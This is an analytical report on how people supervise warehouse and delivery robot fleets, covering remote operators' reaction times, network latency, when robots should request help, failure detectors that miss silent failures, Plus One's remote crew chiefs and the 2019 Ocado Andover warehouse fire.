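Remote operators get less information than drivers, who can feel the car slow down, hear the traffic and look out of the side window. Clare Mutzenich and colleagues expected remote operators to need longer to gain situation awareness, according to a summary of their article by Royal Holloway (2021). Delayed signals and limited perception add to the difficulty, and remote operators may not feel present in the vehicle.

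We have learned more from experiments since then about what helps remote operators than about how many seconds they need. Mutzenich (2022), in *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, tested people's understanding of driving videos with and without a rear-view picture and found that their situation awareness was worse with it. She also varied whether people could hear sound from the scene, but she highlights only the harm from the rear view. An extra camera may take attention away from the main one. *Introducing ROADS*, a study of ways to guide automated cars past road works, mentions an earlier experiment in which participants had seven monitors and some said one would be enough.

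In another of Mutzenich's experiments, people watched 360-degree driving videos and chose how to respond. They were faster and more accurate with a headset than with a screen. A headset may therefore help an operator assist one vehicle at a time, but a supervisor wearing one cannot easily monitor the rest of the fleet. In Mutzenich's study of remotely operated forklifts, participants' comments suggest that being able to vary the video feed helps in warehouses. This is compatible with the rear-view result if operators choose the view they need instead of watching every view at once.

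A replay could show a supervisor what happened before the robot requested help, but watching the previous ten seconds at normal speed takes ten seconds. That delay is probably worthwhile if the robot has stopped, but could be a serious mistake if it is still moving.

Remote operators also respond later if they have been doing something else. Newcastle University's *Distractions significantly delay remote drivers’ reaction time* (2024) reports that a reading task slowed remote drivers' reactions by an average of 5.3 seconds. That is several times the delay that Zhang and colleagues found for distracted drivers inside a car, even those holding a device. The experiments are too different for an exact comparison, but a remote driver who is reading can't feel the vehicle brake. A company that gives supervisors paperwork to do during quiet periods should allow for this delay.

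### Recovering after automation fails

People who are physically present can also be slow to understand a situation. In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris published an experiment in which people made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, which then failed. People who had been out of the loop took longer to decide what to do, as did those with poorer situation awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought this was mainly because people had been receiving information passively instead of working with it. These effects were smaller when people kept more control over the decisions.

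Other experiments had similar results. In one described by Gouraud and colleagues, air traffic controllers who passively monitored traffic took longer to answer questions about it and remembered less as it got busier. In another, people whom researchers had removed from control of a system reacted more slowly and less accurately.

This is a problem for request-driven supervision, because the supervisor has often made no decisions about a robot before the robot asks for help. Keeping the supervisor involved in every robot's decisions would help, but one person could not look after many robots that way. It is more practical for the robot to send a short explanation with its request, such as where it was going and what it has already tried. The supervisor would still need to check the explanation, since a robot with a wrong model of its surroundings may send a wrong one.

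### The 161-second intervention

Nickerson and Skiena cite an average of 161 seconds for interventions in remote driving, about 60 times the average take-over time of 2.7 seconds in a car. The figure comes from *Evaluation of Operator Interventions in Autonomous Off-Road Driving* (Scholtz, Antonishek and Young, 2003), a study of vehicles that drove themselves across open country and sometimes needed an operator's help. It measures how long an intervention took rather than how long the operator took to react, so it is closer to interaction time, and comparing it with a driver's take-over time would be a mistake.

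Interventions of 161 seconds greatly reduce the number of robots one person can handle. In the warehouse example, where each robot runs for 100 minutes between problems, fan-out falls from 101 robots with one-minute interventions to about 38. Nickerson and Skiena consider an operator who has to help four vehicles in turn. The last vehicle waits for three interventions, which leaves it unmonitored for just over eight minutes.

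Two later papers followed up this work. Scholtz, Antonishek and Young (2004), in *Operator Interventions in Autonomous Off-Road Driving*, compared interventions in dry and wooded terrain and measured how long operators needed to gain situation awareness in each. Scholtz (2004), in *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, used both intervention time and the time needed to gain situation awareness, and concluded that one operator could control two such vehicles in either terrain. By the basic fan-out formula, each vehicle must then run unaided for at least as long as an intervention lasts. If interventions lasted 161 seconds, each vehicle would need to run unaided for just under three minutes, which is very modest by the standards of a warehouse robot.

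The 161 seconds is an average from one early study and should not be treated as a constant of remote operation. Nickerson and Skiena warned against generalising from it and thought better interfaces might reduce it. Choosing between two routes that a robot proposes should take far less time than driving it out of a ditch.

Long interventions still happen with more recent robots. *Towards Reducing Human Supervision in Fielded Multi-Agent Systems*, by Biggie and Heckman, reports that the University of Colorado team's robots explored with little help in DARPA's underground search competition, but two critical interventions took up 14 minutes of the 60-minute prize run. Operators in the Australian cave runs, by contrast, spent less than nine minutes out of four hours driving robots.

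### Deciding when to step in

Even a supervisor who understands the situation may be right to wait. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, from the Australian research agency CSIRO, reports a test of this with 27 people (11 novices, 11 with some robotics experience and 5 experts). They watched the same recordings of a simulated tracked robot exploring four tunnels. In each tunnel, the robot eventually ran into trouble, and the person could intervene once by giving it a new destination. The researchers then continued the simulation to see how much more of the tunnel the robot explored.

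Novices intervened earliest, usually because the robot had stopped or was close to an obstacle. Experts and people with some experience waited until nearer the moment of failure, which the researchers defined as 10 seconds after the robot got stuck. Robots explored more after help from either of these two groups than they did alone. Help from novices made no significant difference, and in some cases the robot did worse. In one tunnel, several novices and people with some experience sent the robot into a narrow passage, while experts steered it away from the place where it had failed.

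Novices nonetheless rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.8 for experts and 4.2 for people with some experience, although only 19 of the 27 participants gave a rating. Most participants, especially novices, preferred the robot to ask for help.

In one of the four tunnels, unlike in the others, the robot generally did better without human help. Its only serious mistake came late, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a shorter unexplored one. Few people noticed, because the robot kept moving and there was no obvious sign of failure.

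The study is a useful warning against rewarding supervisors for speed. A company that measured only how soon people intervened would rank the novices first, although their help was the least useful. But the study had only five experts, so the differences between groups are uncertain. The statistical tests also treat all 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four, so the results are probably less conclusive than they appear from the paper's figures. The robot was also stuck in an empty tunnel, where it could wait, and a delay would be much more dangerous if the robot were moving towards a person.

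### What network latency changes

In remote driving, network latency delays both the video sent to the operator and the commands sent back to the vehicle. If a forklift moves at 3 metres a second and the two delays total 0.4 seconds, it travels 1.2 metres between something appearing in front of its camera and the operator's command arriving, even if the operator reacts instantly.

The delay also makes steering less stable. A driver who turns the wheel and sees nothing happen may turn it further, then find that the vehicle has turned too much. A simple model shows why. Let x be the vehicle's sideways distance from its intended path, τ the total delay in seconds (the driver's reaction time plus network latency), and k how strongly the driver corrects an error:

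$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -k\,x(t-\tau)$$

The driver is always correcting the error from τ seconds ago, where τ is the driver's reaction time plus the network latency. If k is how strongly the driver corrects, the vehicle returns smoothly to its path when kτ is below about 0.37. Above that it overshoots and swings from side to side, and above about 1.57 the swings grow. With k at 1 per second, a driver who reacts in 0.25 seconds can tolerate only about 0.12 seconds of network latency before the vehicle starts to overshoot. A driver who corrects half as strongly can tolerate twice the total delay, but the vehicle then takes longer to get back on course. Real vehicles are more complicated, and a good driver can learn to anticipate the delay.

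Remote drivers seem to learn a gentler style with experience. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) found that harsh braking was one of their most frequent problems, along with harsh acceleration and braking late for traffic signs. Latency is probably only part of the reason, because a remote driver also can't feel the vehicle speeding up or slowing down. Drivers with more than 2,000 kilometres of experience said that their driving had become more controlled as they got to know the system.

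*Operating in the Unknown*, a 2025 simulator experiment on latency, judged its participants' performance "good enough" but called for studies of remote operation in real conditions. Much of this research still takes place under favourable conditions. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) tested 23 mostly young participants on a single road-works scenario, on a fairly straight road in ideal conditions. Its authors describe the results as a best-case baseline.

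Latency matters much less for remote assistance than for remote steering. It adds little to the time the supervisor takes to answer, and the robot then steers itself using its own sensors, without a network delay.

A supervisor's answer can cause harm if it is outdated by the time the robot acts on it. For example, the supervisor may say that an aisle is clear just before someone walks into it. The robot therefore has to treat the answer as advice and check for itself before moving. If it obeys without checking, even a short delay can be dangerous, including the time the supervisor spends thinking.

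### How far the robot travels

A warehouse robot moving at 1.5 metres a second covers 15 metres during a 10-second intervention if it doesn't slow down. The distance is simply speed multiplied by time, so it grows quickly for faster vehicles:

| Time | Warehouse robot, 1.5 metres a second | Car, 68 miles an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 seconds (average take-over by a driver) | 4 metres | 83 metres |
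| 7 seconds (situation awareness after distraction) | 10.5 metres | 213 metres |
| 10 seconds | 15 metres | 304 metres |

The robot also needs room to brake. If it moves at speed v, slows down at a rate a and receives the stop command after L seconds, it can avoid a stationary hazard at distance d only if

$$vL + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le d$$

Suppose the warehouse robot brakes at 1 metre per second squared, so that it needs about 1.1 metres to stop. If its own obstacle detection has failed and a worker is standing 3 metres ahead, the stop command has to arrive within 1.25 seconds. That is less than half the average take-over time for drivers, most of whom had an alert. A remote supervisor who must first notice the worker on one of several video feeds has almost no chance of stopping the robot in time. A 10-second intervention would be fast enough only if the robot moved at about 0.3 metres a second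 or slower, a fifth of its normal speed.

If the hazard is a spill 30 metres away, the supervisor has about 19 seconds to notice it and stop the robot. That is enough for an attentive person, but may not be for someone busy with another robot. Stopping requires less understanding of the situation than choosing a new route, so where it is safe to stop, a supervisor can press an emergency stop first and investigate afterwards.

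People are therefore most useful against hazards that develop slowly or lie well ahead, such as a growing traffic jam, a closed aisle or a robot that keeps returning to the same obstacle. They can also help once a robot has stopped safely, when a delay reduces output but doesn't put anyone at risk. Only onboard systems can reliably deal with a person stepping out from behind a shelf, a box falling in front of the robot or a sudden loss of grip. Those systems can also fail, and a remote supervisor would usually be too late to take their place, so a robot that works near people needs a second, independent way to detect obstacles and stop.

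## Experiments in which robots decide when to ask for help

Request-driven supervision makes the robot's software, rather than the supervisor, responsible for detecting the fault, which is the first step of an intervention. People get tired and can't effectively watch many robots at once, as Robohub's *Interactive fleet learning* (2023) explains, so it makes sense for robots to call when they need attention. Cost is another reason to use requests. Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025) note in *ARMADA* that systems in which a person has to watch for failures have mostly stayed at one operator per robot. Warehouse picking companies already rely on requests, but most published experiments use robot arms in laboratories.

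These arms run on a learned *policy*, a program trained on examples that turns camera images and joint positions into movements. Unlike a warehouse robot, which can report how far it has strayed from a planned path, a learned policy usually has no plan to check against, so the software has to infer from indirect signs that something is going wrong.

### Signals and thresholds

| Signal | How the software measures it | When it misleads |
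|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Compares the movements that several copies of the policy propose, or several runs of one copy | Two movements are equally good, or every copy makes the same mistake |
| Novelty | Compares the current scene with the training examples | The scene is unfamiliar but harmless |
| Predicted failure | Uses a second program, trained on past attempts, to estimate the chance of failure | The failure is unlike any in the training data |
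| Lack of progress | Compares the attempt with successful ones, or has an AI model judge the video | The robot is slow but will succeed |

Novelty is a particularly weak reason for a robot to call a person. *EqC* (2026) points out that an adaptable policy may cope with a strange scene, while robots often fail in familiar ones because an object slips or small errors add up. *RAFAIL* (2026) adds that a harmless change can set off an alert while a subtle but serious error does not. Some monitors therefore combine signals. Sentinel, described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), looks for erratic movements and separately uses an AI model to judge progress. This covers more kinds of failure, but calling a person whenever either detector fires can increase false alarms.

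A signal becomes a request when it crosses a threshold. Developers often set the threshold from successful attempts. If 5 per cent of those would have crossed it, about one good attempt in twenty will lead to a needless call. A single high reading may mean nothing, so Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, add up the excess over time:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - \mu_0 - k)$$

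Here z is the current reading, μ₀ is its usual level in successful attempts and k is an allowance for noise. The robot calls for help when S passes the threshold. Suppose μ₀ is 1, k is 0.2 and the threshold is 1.8. One reading of 1.7 raises S from 0 to 0.5, and three normal readings bring it back to 0. Four readings of 1.7 in a row raise it to 2 and trigger a call. This keeps brief spikes from triggering calls, but it also delays the report of a real failure until the fourth reading.

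Yu and colleagues tested a complete system in which robots decide when to ask for help. Their detector measures the distance between the robot's attempt so far and the closest of 50 human demonstrations. When that distance crosses a threshold, the robot requests help, and the software assigns the oldest request in the queue to an idle operator. If necessary, the robot first moves back to an earlier position while a person restores the scene. The threshold can be adjusted in response to missed failures and false alarms.

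The detector caught 98 per cent of failures when the robot poured marbles into a bowl, but only 78 per cent when it hung a mug on a holder. It raised a false alarm in 9 per cent of successful attempts with the marbles and 18 per cent with the mug. One false alarm came when the robot took unusually long to grasp the mug and then succeeded. After two rounds of retraining on the operators' corrections, the intervention rate had fallen by 23 percentage points, compared with 9 points for an older system that needed a person watching full-time. The new system needed more interventions in the first round, which may explain part of the difference.

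### Fleet-DAgger

Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, extended this idea to several people and many robots. In what they call *interactive fleet learning*, the robots share one policy, call on a small group of people and all learn from each correction. (DAgger is short for "dataset aggregation", an earlier method that adds human corrections to a policy's training data.) Fleet-DAgger repeats four steps:

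1. The software gives each robot a priority score, based on its situation and the current policy. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if someone is free.
2. People who are resetting a stuck robot finish the job. People who are controlling a robot remotely stay for a minimum time, so that they don't jump back and forth, and stay longer if its priority remains high.
3. Each free person goes to the robot with the highest score among those without help.
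4. The software records what each person did in each situation, adds it to the shared training data and updates the policy for the whole fleet. Resets add no training data.

The versions differ only in how they score robots. One scores them at random, while another puts the most uncertain robots first and then the stuck ones. Hoque and colleagues' version, C.U.R., starts with stuck robots ("constraint violations"), followed by uncertain ones and then those at risk of getting stuck. For an initial period it leaves stuck robots where they are, because the policy is still poor and people's time is better spent on demonstrations than on resetting robots that will soon get stuck again.

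To compare versions, Hoque and colleagues defined the *return on human effort*:

$$\text{ROHE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{M}{N}\cdot\frac{\sum_t \sum_i r_{i,t}}{1+\sum_t h_t}\right]$$

M is the number of people, N is the number of robots, r is the reward that robot i earns at time t (1 for a completed task), and h is the number of people giving help at that time. The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero. Suppose ten people supervise 100 robots, which complete 5,000 tasks and use 200 units of human time. The return is 0.1 × 5,000 / 201, or about 2.5. If the robots learn to do the same work with half the help, the return rises to about 5.

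This measures efficiency but is a poor guide to safety, because an accident lowers the result only through the tasks it prevents. A fleet that does very little can also get a high result. In one test, a version that scored robots only by uncertainty had the highest return early on because it had asked for almost no help, although it had completed very few tasks.

The main experiments simulated 100 robots and ten supervisors for 10,000 time steps. The robots were humanoids learning to walk, four-legged robots learning to walk, or mechanical hands learning to turn a cube. C.U.R. completed more tasks than the other versions in all three cases, and its return on human effort was up to 8.8 times as high. The supervisors were fully trained programs, so these results provide little evidence of how many robots ten people could handle.

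The researchers then ran the trained policies for another 10,000 steps with resets but no corrections, to see how much each fleet had learned:

| Who received corrections during training | Tasks completed, humanoid | Tasks completed, four-legged | Tasks completed, hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 33 | 70 |
| Random robots | 746 | 207 | 7,360 |
| Most uncertain robots | 618 | 257 | 3,032 |
| Robots chosen by C.U.R. | 771 | 257 | 6,033 |
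| Supervisor program in control | 894 | 293 | 21,609 |

Random help worked surprisingly well. It took about as much supervisor time as C.U.R., and with it the humanoids learned nearly as much and the hands learned more. C.U.R. had its clearest advantage with the four-legged robots, which needed 64 resets, compared with 232 with random help. So a fleet doesn't always learn most from corrections to the robots that most need rescuing. Random help may have an advantage because it also reaches robots that make mistakes without registering as uncertain, though the experiment did not test this.

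Adding supervisors brought diminishing returns. One supervisor could not reset 100 walking robots as fast as they fell. Ten supervisors gave the highest return on human effort, and 50 achieved little more than 25.

In a smaller experiment, four physical robot arms in two laboratories about a kilometre apart pushed cubes to targets, with two people helping over the internet. C.U.R. again did best, but by a small margin. One reason for the small margin was that people sometimes chose between two equally good pushes. The policy learned both and then registered as uncertain when it needed no help. Hoque and colleagues also list assumptions that the evidence on human supervisors contradicts, such as that supervisors have perfect situation awareness and switch between robots without delay.

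### Fleet learning in 2026

Newer systems learn much more from the robots' own attempts. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one policy on 16 two-armed robots doing eight tasks, such as restocking groceries and making tea. The policy learned from successes, failures and occasional human interventions. It reached an average success rate of 95 per cent, typically after a few hours of practice.

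*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports an experiment with up to 96 robots. Human demonstrations and corrections first brought average success on five tasks to 81 per cent. The robots then practised without further corrections. When one failed, the software searched the whole fleet's successful attempts for similar moments and trained the policy more heavily on those. Average success rose to 97 per cent, and the robots outperformed six human operators on every task. In the largest test, packing a phone and its accessories into a box, success rose from 79.2 to 98.3 per cent on two robots that had taken no part in the training.

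Learning from human corrections did not scale as well. As the fleet grew, the benefits levelled off on two tasks and success declined on a third. *Learning from Fleet Experience* suggests that people may have had too many robots to monitor and correct. The quality of corrections is another limit. In a simulation study with eight people who knew how to control robots remotely, *Q-OIL* (2026) found that the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 per cent of corrections, depending on the person. A system that copies every correction will therefore learn some actions that are no better than its own.

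The improvement in phone packing would greatly reduce the need for help. If 96 robots each packed a box every two and a half minutes, they would make about 38 attempts a minute. About eight attempts a minute would fail at the old success rate, compared with roughly one every minute and a half at the new rate. But the robots in this experiment did not have to recognise their own failures. Operators labelled every attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene.

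### When several robots ask at once

Yu and colleagues' system handles requests in the order they arrive, while Fleet-DAgger ranks robots by a priority score. C.U.R. puts stuck robots first, which makes sense if the main harm from a stuck robot is lost output. If a moving robot could injure someone, it should come before one that has already stopped.

Planning routes around supervisors' availability may avoid some of these conflicts. Dahiya's University of Waterloo thesis, *Route Planning and Operator Allocation in Robot Fleets* (2023), develops a way to do this for robots crossing a city. Suppose a robot can reach its destination alone in ten minutes, or in five by a shorter route on which it needs help. If an operator will be free in three minutes, the robot should wait and arrive after eight. If it can wait at the start of that route for only two minutes, it may have to take the longer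 route. Dahiya's method searches for the fastest combination of route, waiting and help.

With several robots, each plan uses operator time that the next robot might have needed, so the order of planning matters. Eight robots can be planned in 40,320 orders. Dahiya tested a simpler method than comparing them all, which builds the order one robot at a time, choosing whichever looks best at each step. It performed nearly as well as the best possible order.

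Robots also get stuck in ways that no plan foresees. Calculating the best use of operators for every possible state of the fleet quickly becomes impossible as the fleet grows, since twenty robots with ten possible states each have 10²⁰ combinations. Dahiya's solution is the *Whittle index*, which software can calculate for each robot separately. If helping a robot carried a penalty, its index would be the penalty at which helping it and leaving it alone were equally worthwhile. Operators go to the robots with the highest indices.

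This works only if raising the penalty for help never makes help worthwhile in a state where it wasn't before. Dahiya found conditions that guarantee this and applied them to two common patterns of robot failure. In simulations, the index came close to the best possible allocation and beat other methods that can handle large fleets. A company would still need to know how likely its robots are to get stuck in each situation, and it may be able to learn this only from its own records.

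### Choosing the threshold

A low threshold brings many needless requests, and a high one leaves robots to carry on when they are wrong. The best compromise depends on what each mistake costs. If answering a request costs c, and a request from a robot that really is failing prevents a loss of m, the robot should ask when the probability of failure, p, satisfies

$$p > \frac{c}{m}$$

If a call for help takes one minute of a supervisor's time and could prevent a blockage that wastes 30 minutes of work, the robot should call whenever the chance of failure exceeds 1 in 30. Most calls close to this threshold will be needless, but they are still worth making. When supervisors are busy, each call also delays other robots, so the threshold should rise. It could fall when supervisors have little to do.

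The calculation depends on a good estimate of p. If the policy has misinterpreted the task, the estimate may be close to zero, in which case the robot will not call for help at any practical threshold.

### Robots that never call

In one of Rao and colleagues' simulated kitchens, a robot turned on the wrong burner instead of turning off the right one. Its uncertainty stayed low throughout, and the researchers concluded that sampling more movements from the policy would probably not have corrected the mistake. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) describes a robot that failed to pick up a bowl and then moved its empty gripper towards the plate. In *silent* failures like these, the robot continues as if nothing had gone wrong and does not ask for help.

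In tests, robots often fail without calling for help. Rao and colleagues compared nine failure detectors in eight simulated settings and on one real two-armed robot, aiming for false alarms in 10 per cent of successful attempts. On average, the worst detector caught 45 per cent of failures and the best caught 69 per cent. If a fleet made 1,000 attempts and 50 failed, the best detector would miss about 15 failures and make 95 needless calls at those rates.

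The averages combine very different results from different settings. One detector caught 90 per cent of failures in one simulation and 6 per cent in another. It compares successive plans where they overlap, but in the second simulation the robot finished each plan before making the next, so the detector had nothing to compare. The detector with the best average caught 94 per cent of failures on the real robot but only 40 per cent in one of the simulations. A company therefore can't rely on a published detection rate without testing the detector on its own robots and tasks.

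Looking inside the policy may help detect failures. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) identified patterns in a policy's internal activity that correspond to recognisable ideas, such as "gripper near the bowl" or "about to close the gripper". If the second pattern is active without the first, the robot is probably about to close its gripper too early. In simulated tests of one policy, their monitor's scores separated failures from successes almost perfectly (0.991 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1). The share of failures that such a monitor catches depends on the score threshold the company sets.

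Silent failures also interfere with learning. Fleet-DAgger collects corrections only from robots that receive help, so a robot that is wrong but never asks for help may keep repeating its mistake. If the robot's own software reports success, the failed attempt may even enter the training data as a good example. Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, studied such false successes in simulation. In a peg-insertion task, a detector that used only joint movements found 65 per cent of them, while one that used a camera found 94 per cent. A peg slightly out of place looks wrong but barely changes how the arm moves. Even the 65 per cent is probably too high for a real robot, because Bedi's simulated sensors had no noise.

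### Independent checks

The camera's advantage suggests using a monitor that doesn't depend on the policy. AI models that interpret video are a candidate, since one model could watch many types of robot. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 of them on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources. The score was *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures and the share of successes that a model judges correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash from 2025, scored 0.77. No model exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks, where the outcome can depend on a small area of contact between two parts.

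When the evidence was unclear, the models tended to judge that the robot had succeeded, which is the more dangerous error for a monitor. Cropping the video to the relevant area raised the best score by about two percentage points. Newer models may do better, but recordings from real warehouses are also difficult. *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (2026) reports an accuracy of 73 per cent on one set of these recordings.

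Adding monitors helps only if they make different mistakes. Two detectors that each miss 30 per cent of failures would together miss 9 per cent if their errors were independent, but still 30 per cent if both missed the same ones. In Navasardyan and colleagues' tests, a majority vote among the three best models scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one alone. Yu and colleagues also gained little from adding a second detector to theirs.

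People could instead check a random sample of the attempts that no software has flagged, though none of these experiments tested this. Suppose that a fleet makes 2,000 unflagged attempts a day and 1 per cent of them are silent failures. Checking 100 attempts would find, on average, one of the 20 failures. Random checks are therefore much better for measuring how common silent failures are than for catching them. If 300 checks find none, the company can be about 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent, provided that the people checking would have recognised a failure. Any failures the checks find would also give the fleet corrections that it would never have requested.

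## Evidence from warehouses and delivery robots at work

Records from working fleets would be expected to include the rare faults that researchers have to stage. But companies mostly count how often people helped a robot, which leaves out faults that nobody noticed.

### Who notices and who steps in

How people supervise warehouse robots depends largely on whether anyone can reach them. On Amazon's floors, technicians in signalling vests walk among the robots to fetch fallen items. Robotic arms that pick parcels stay in one place and may get help from people in another city.

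Robots on a storage grid are harder to reach. Ocado, a British online grocer, packs goods into a solid block of containers, and robots drive across the top to lift the containers out. Its warehouse in Andover, in the south of England, had two of these grids, each about 120 metres long, 80 metres wide and 6 metres high. According to Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019), the grids' design did not allow for human access.

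| Type of robot | Who or what notices a fault | What stops the robot | Does a person enter the robot area? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile robots on an open floor | The robot, staff at dashboards or a technician nearby | The robot itself, or a technician's vest if the robot comes too close | Often |
| Robots on a grid | The control software, or staff if the software misses it | The robot itself, or a command by radio | Rarely, and some grids make no provision for it |
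| Picking arms | The arm's software, or a camera that checks its work | The arm waits when it is unsure | Only if remote help fails |

People do work inside some grids, as the job that Crown Staffing advertised in Kentucky shows.

A visit to one robot can also hold up others. If a technician spends five minutes with a stopped robot, and ten robots nearby each lose a minute slowing down or going around, the fleet loses ten robot-minutes on top of the stopped robot's downtime. The fan-out formula leaves out these ten minutes because it treats robots as independent.

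Independent research on the people who do this work is scarce. In *How Many Robots Is Too Many?*, Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski (2024) reviewed 35 non-military experiments in which one person supervised several mobile robots. They work at Germany's federal institute for occupational safety, so they looked for effects on the worker as well as on output. Most of the experiments were about search and rescue, and logistics was one of several fields with little research.

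Twenty-two of the experiments measured workload, usually with a questionnaire. Only three measured how long robots waited because the person's attention was elsewhere. The review excluded fixed robot arms and teams with more than one supervisor, so it leaves out much of what happens in a warehouse.

Injury records don't supply the missing evidence. A warehouse's injury rate combines strained backs, falls and collisions, so it may rise after robots arrive only because people at the picking stations have to work faster. The rate also leaves out every fault that could have hurt someone but didn't.

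### Plus One's crew chiefs

Plus One Robotics has published more about its remote staff than most warehouse robot companies have. While one of its arms carries a parcel away, a fixed camera photographs the pile, and software on a nearby computer chooses the next pick. If the software's confidence in a pick is too low, it sends a request through a service called Yonder. Robotics 24/7 reported in 2024 that a crew chief then sees the robot's camera view and tells it which parcel to take. Erik Nieves, the company's chief executive, said that a stopped robot is seldom broken and that "most of the time, it's just confused".

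The figures below are the company's own, from Plus One Robotics' *Our Bet on Human-in-the-Loop Automation*, an article defending its approach against critics.

| The company's figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Crew chiefs respond in 2 to 5 seconds | Any time before the robot asks for help, and how slow the slowest responses are |
| They can fix more than 98% of problems remotely | How long the other problems take |
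| The robot stops for 5 to 10 seconds per intervention | Stops that end with a visit from local staff |
| 3.8 million of 250 million picks needed remote help | Picks that went wrong without a request |

The last row comes from a sample of 60 robots at five customers. It doesn't include the number of arms per crew chief, but the other figures allow an estimate. About one pick in 66 needed help. Nieves said that the arms have to make at least 25 picks a minute, so an arm working at that pace would need help about every 2 minutes 40 seconds. He said an intervention usually takes six seconds. One person could therefore handle about 26 arms with no time to spare, or about 18 if interventions took up 70 per cent of their time. The number would be higher when parcels arrive slowly.

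A crew chief with 18 busy arms would get about 400 calls an hour, or one every nine seconds. This is almost the opposite of Mackworth's clock test. The greater danger is that the crew chief answers the 300th call of the hour out of habit, even though it shows a burst box that the robot should leave alone, rather than that he or she stops paying attention because too little happens. The company's figures here do not include an error rate for its crew chiefs.

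The 2 per cent of problems that need local staff may cause more lost time than all the others. Suppose remote help stops an arm for 7.5 seconds and a visit takes ten minutes. Out of 100 problems, the 98 that a crew chief fixes remotely would stop the arms for about 12 minutes in total, and the other two would stop them for 20. Plus One points out that walking to a robot takes a while in a 500,000-square-foot warehouse, and that warehouses will almost always need local staff.

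Its claims about cost are harder to accept. The company calculated that 300,000 interventions would cost $15 million if done by local staff and $750,000 if done remotely, a saving of $47.50 each. But it wrote that the 3.8 million remote interventions in its sample saved customers nearly $5 million in 2023, or about $1.30 each. Perhaps most of those interventions would not have needed a costly visit. If so, $47.50 is a poor guide to what a customer would save.

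Some mistakes never lead to a request for help because the arm seems to have succeeded. It may pick up two parcels at once, and if one parcel's label is hidden, the sorting machine can send it to the wrong place. Plus One uses a second camera, above the place where the arm puts parcels down, to detect these double picks. For carriers such as DHL, when the camera detects one, the conveyor runs backwards and drops both parcels into a reject bin. An employee separates them while the arm keeps working.

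This check is more independent than a confidence score because the second camera looks at the result, but it can't catch everything. If a box spills, an arm might put the items on the conveyor one by one. Nieves gave this as an example of an action the company doesn't want its AI to learn. Every pick would look successful, although the equipment further along can't sort loose items.

### The Andover fire

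On 5 February 2019, a robot caught fire while charging at Ocado's warehouse in Andover. BBC's *Andover Ocado warehouse fire* described how an electrical fault in a charging unit set light to the plastic lid on top of the robot. Staff did not notice the fault for more than half an hour, and the fire destroyed the warehouse. The fire service later reconstructed the first hour from Ocado's security video.

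| Time | Event | Minutes since ignition |
|---|---|---|
| 01:41 | The fire starts | 0 |
| 02:15 | An engineer sees it | 34 |
| 02:26 | The sprinklers come on | 45 |
| Not stated | Staff turn the sprinklers off for five minutes | – |
| About 02:45 | Staff turn the sprinklers back on and call the fire service | About 64 |

The time of the call is approximate because Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority said only that it came about 30 minutes after the engineer saw the fire. That timing fits an early fire service statement, reported in AOL's *Fire at Ocado warehouse brought under control* (2019), that the fire started at 2.44am. The service probably first heard about the fire then. Measuring the response from 2.44am would leave out the preceding hour, when staff could have acted sooner.

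Nobody noticed the fire for the first 34 minutes of that hour. The building had a system that sampled the air for smoke, but it did not detect the fire as intended. Bainbridge had warned that someone still has to notice when an alarm fails. More staff to answer requests would not have helped during this time, because no alarm had gone off.

The engineers spent the next half-hour deciding what to do, and tried to put the fire out themselves before they called for help. They also turned off the sprinklers for five minutes, perhaps because they thought the fire was out, and turned them back on once they knew it was still burning. The authority found that the fire grew significantly in that time. It was deep inside the grid, where firefighters could not reach it, and it burned for four days. Ocado put the cost at £100 million.

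A second report by Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority, *Presentation* (2019), again listed the late call and the switched-off sprinklers as contributory factors, but also said it was hard to see how anyone could have prevented the loss. That statement appears in a passage defending the firefighters' decisions, so it probably means that they could not have saved the building by the time they arrived. It does not show whether a call at 02:15 would have helped, let alone saved the warehouse.

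Neither report describes what the robots' control system was showing at the time, so we don't know whether the burning robot had stopped responding, or whether a dashboard showed anything unusual that staff could have acted on. We also don't know how many similar fires warehouse staff have put out in the first minute, because those rarely lead to a public report. The reports also give different fleet sizes, more than 500 robots in the first and more than 1,000 in the second.

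### Robots on the pavement

Delivery robots also get stuck, but they work among people who haven't agreed to work with them. Serve Robotics, an American company, had more than 2,000 delivery robots at the end of 2025. According to its annual report to investors, *Form 10-K*, supervisors watch the robots by video and help when necessary, for example at road crossings. If a robot is damaged or its battery is too low to get home, the company sends someone to fetch or repair it.

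*Safety at Serve, from Principle to Practice* (Streeter, 2026) describes two procedures in which Serve's robots alert a supervisor. When a robot recognises that it can't go on, a remote supervisor guides it. When a robot detects an impact, it sends a supervisor an account of what happened, and the supervisor can pass the case to an incident team. Streeter is Serve's head of safety, so this is the company's description of how the system should work.

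Other companies use people much more. Coco, one of Serve's rivals, had people driving its robots remotely with Xbox controllers when Sherwood News wrote about them. In the same article, Serve estimated that its robots could navigate more than 80 per cent of their environment autonomously. A ratio of robots to people would therefore mean something quite different at Coco than at Serve.

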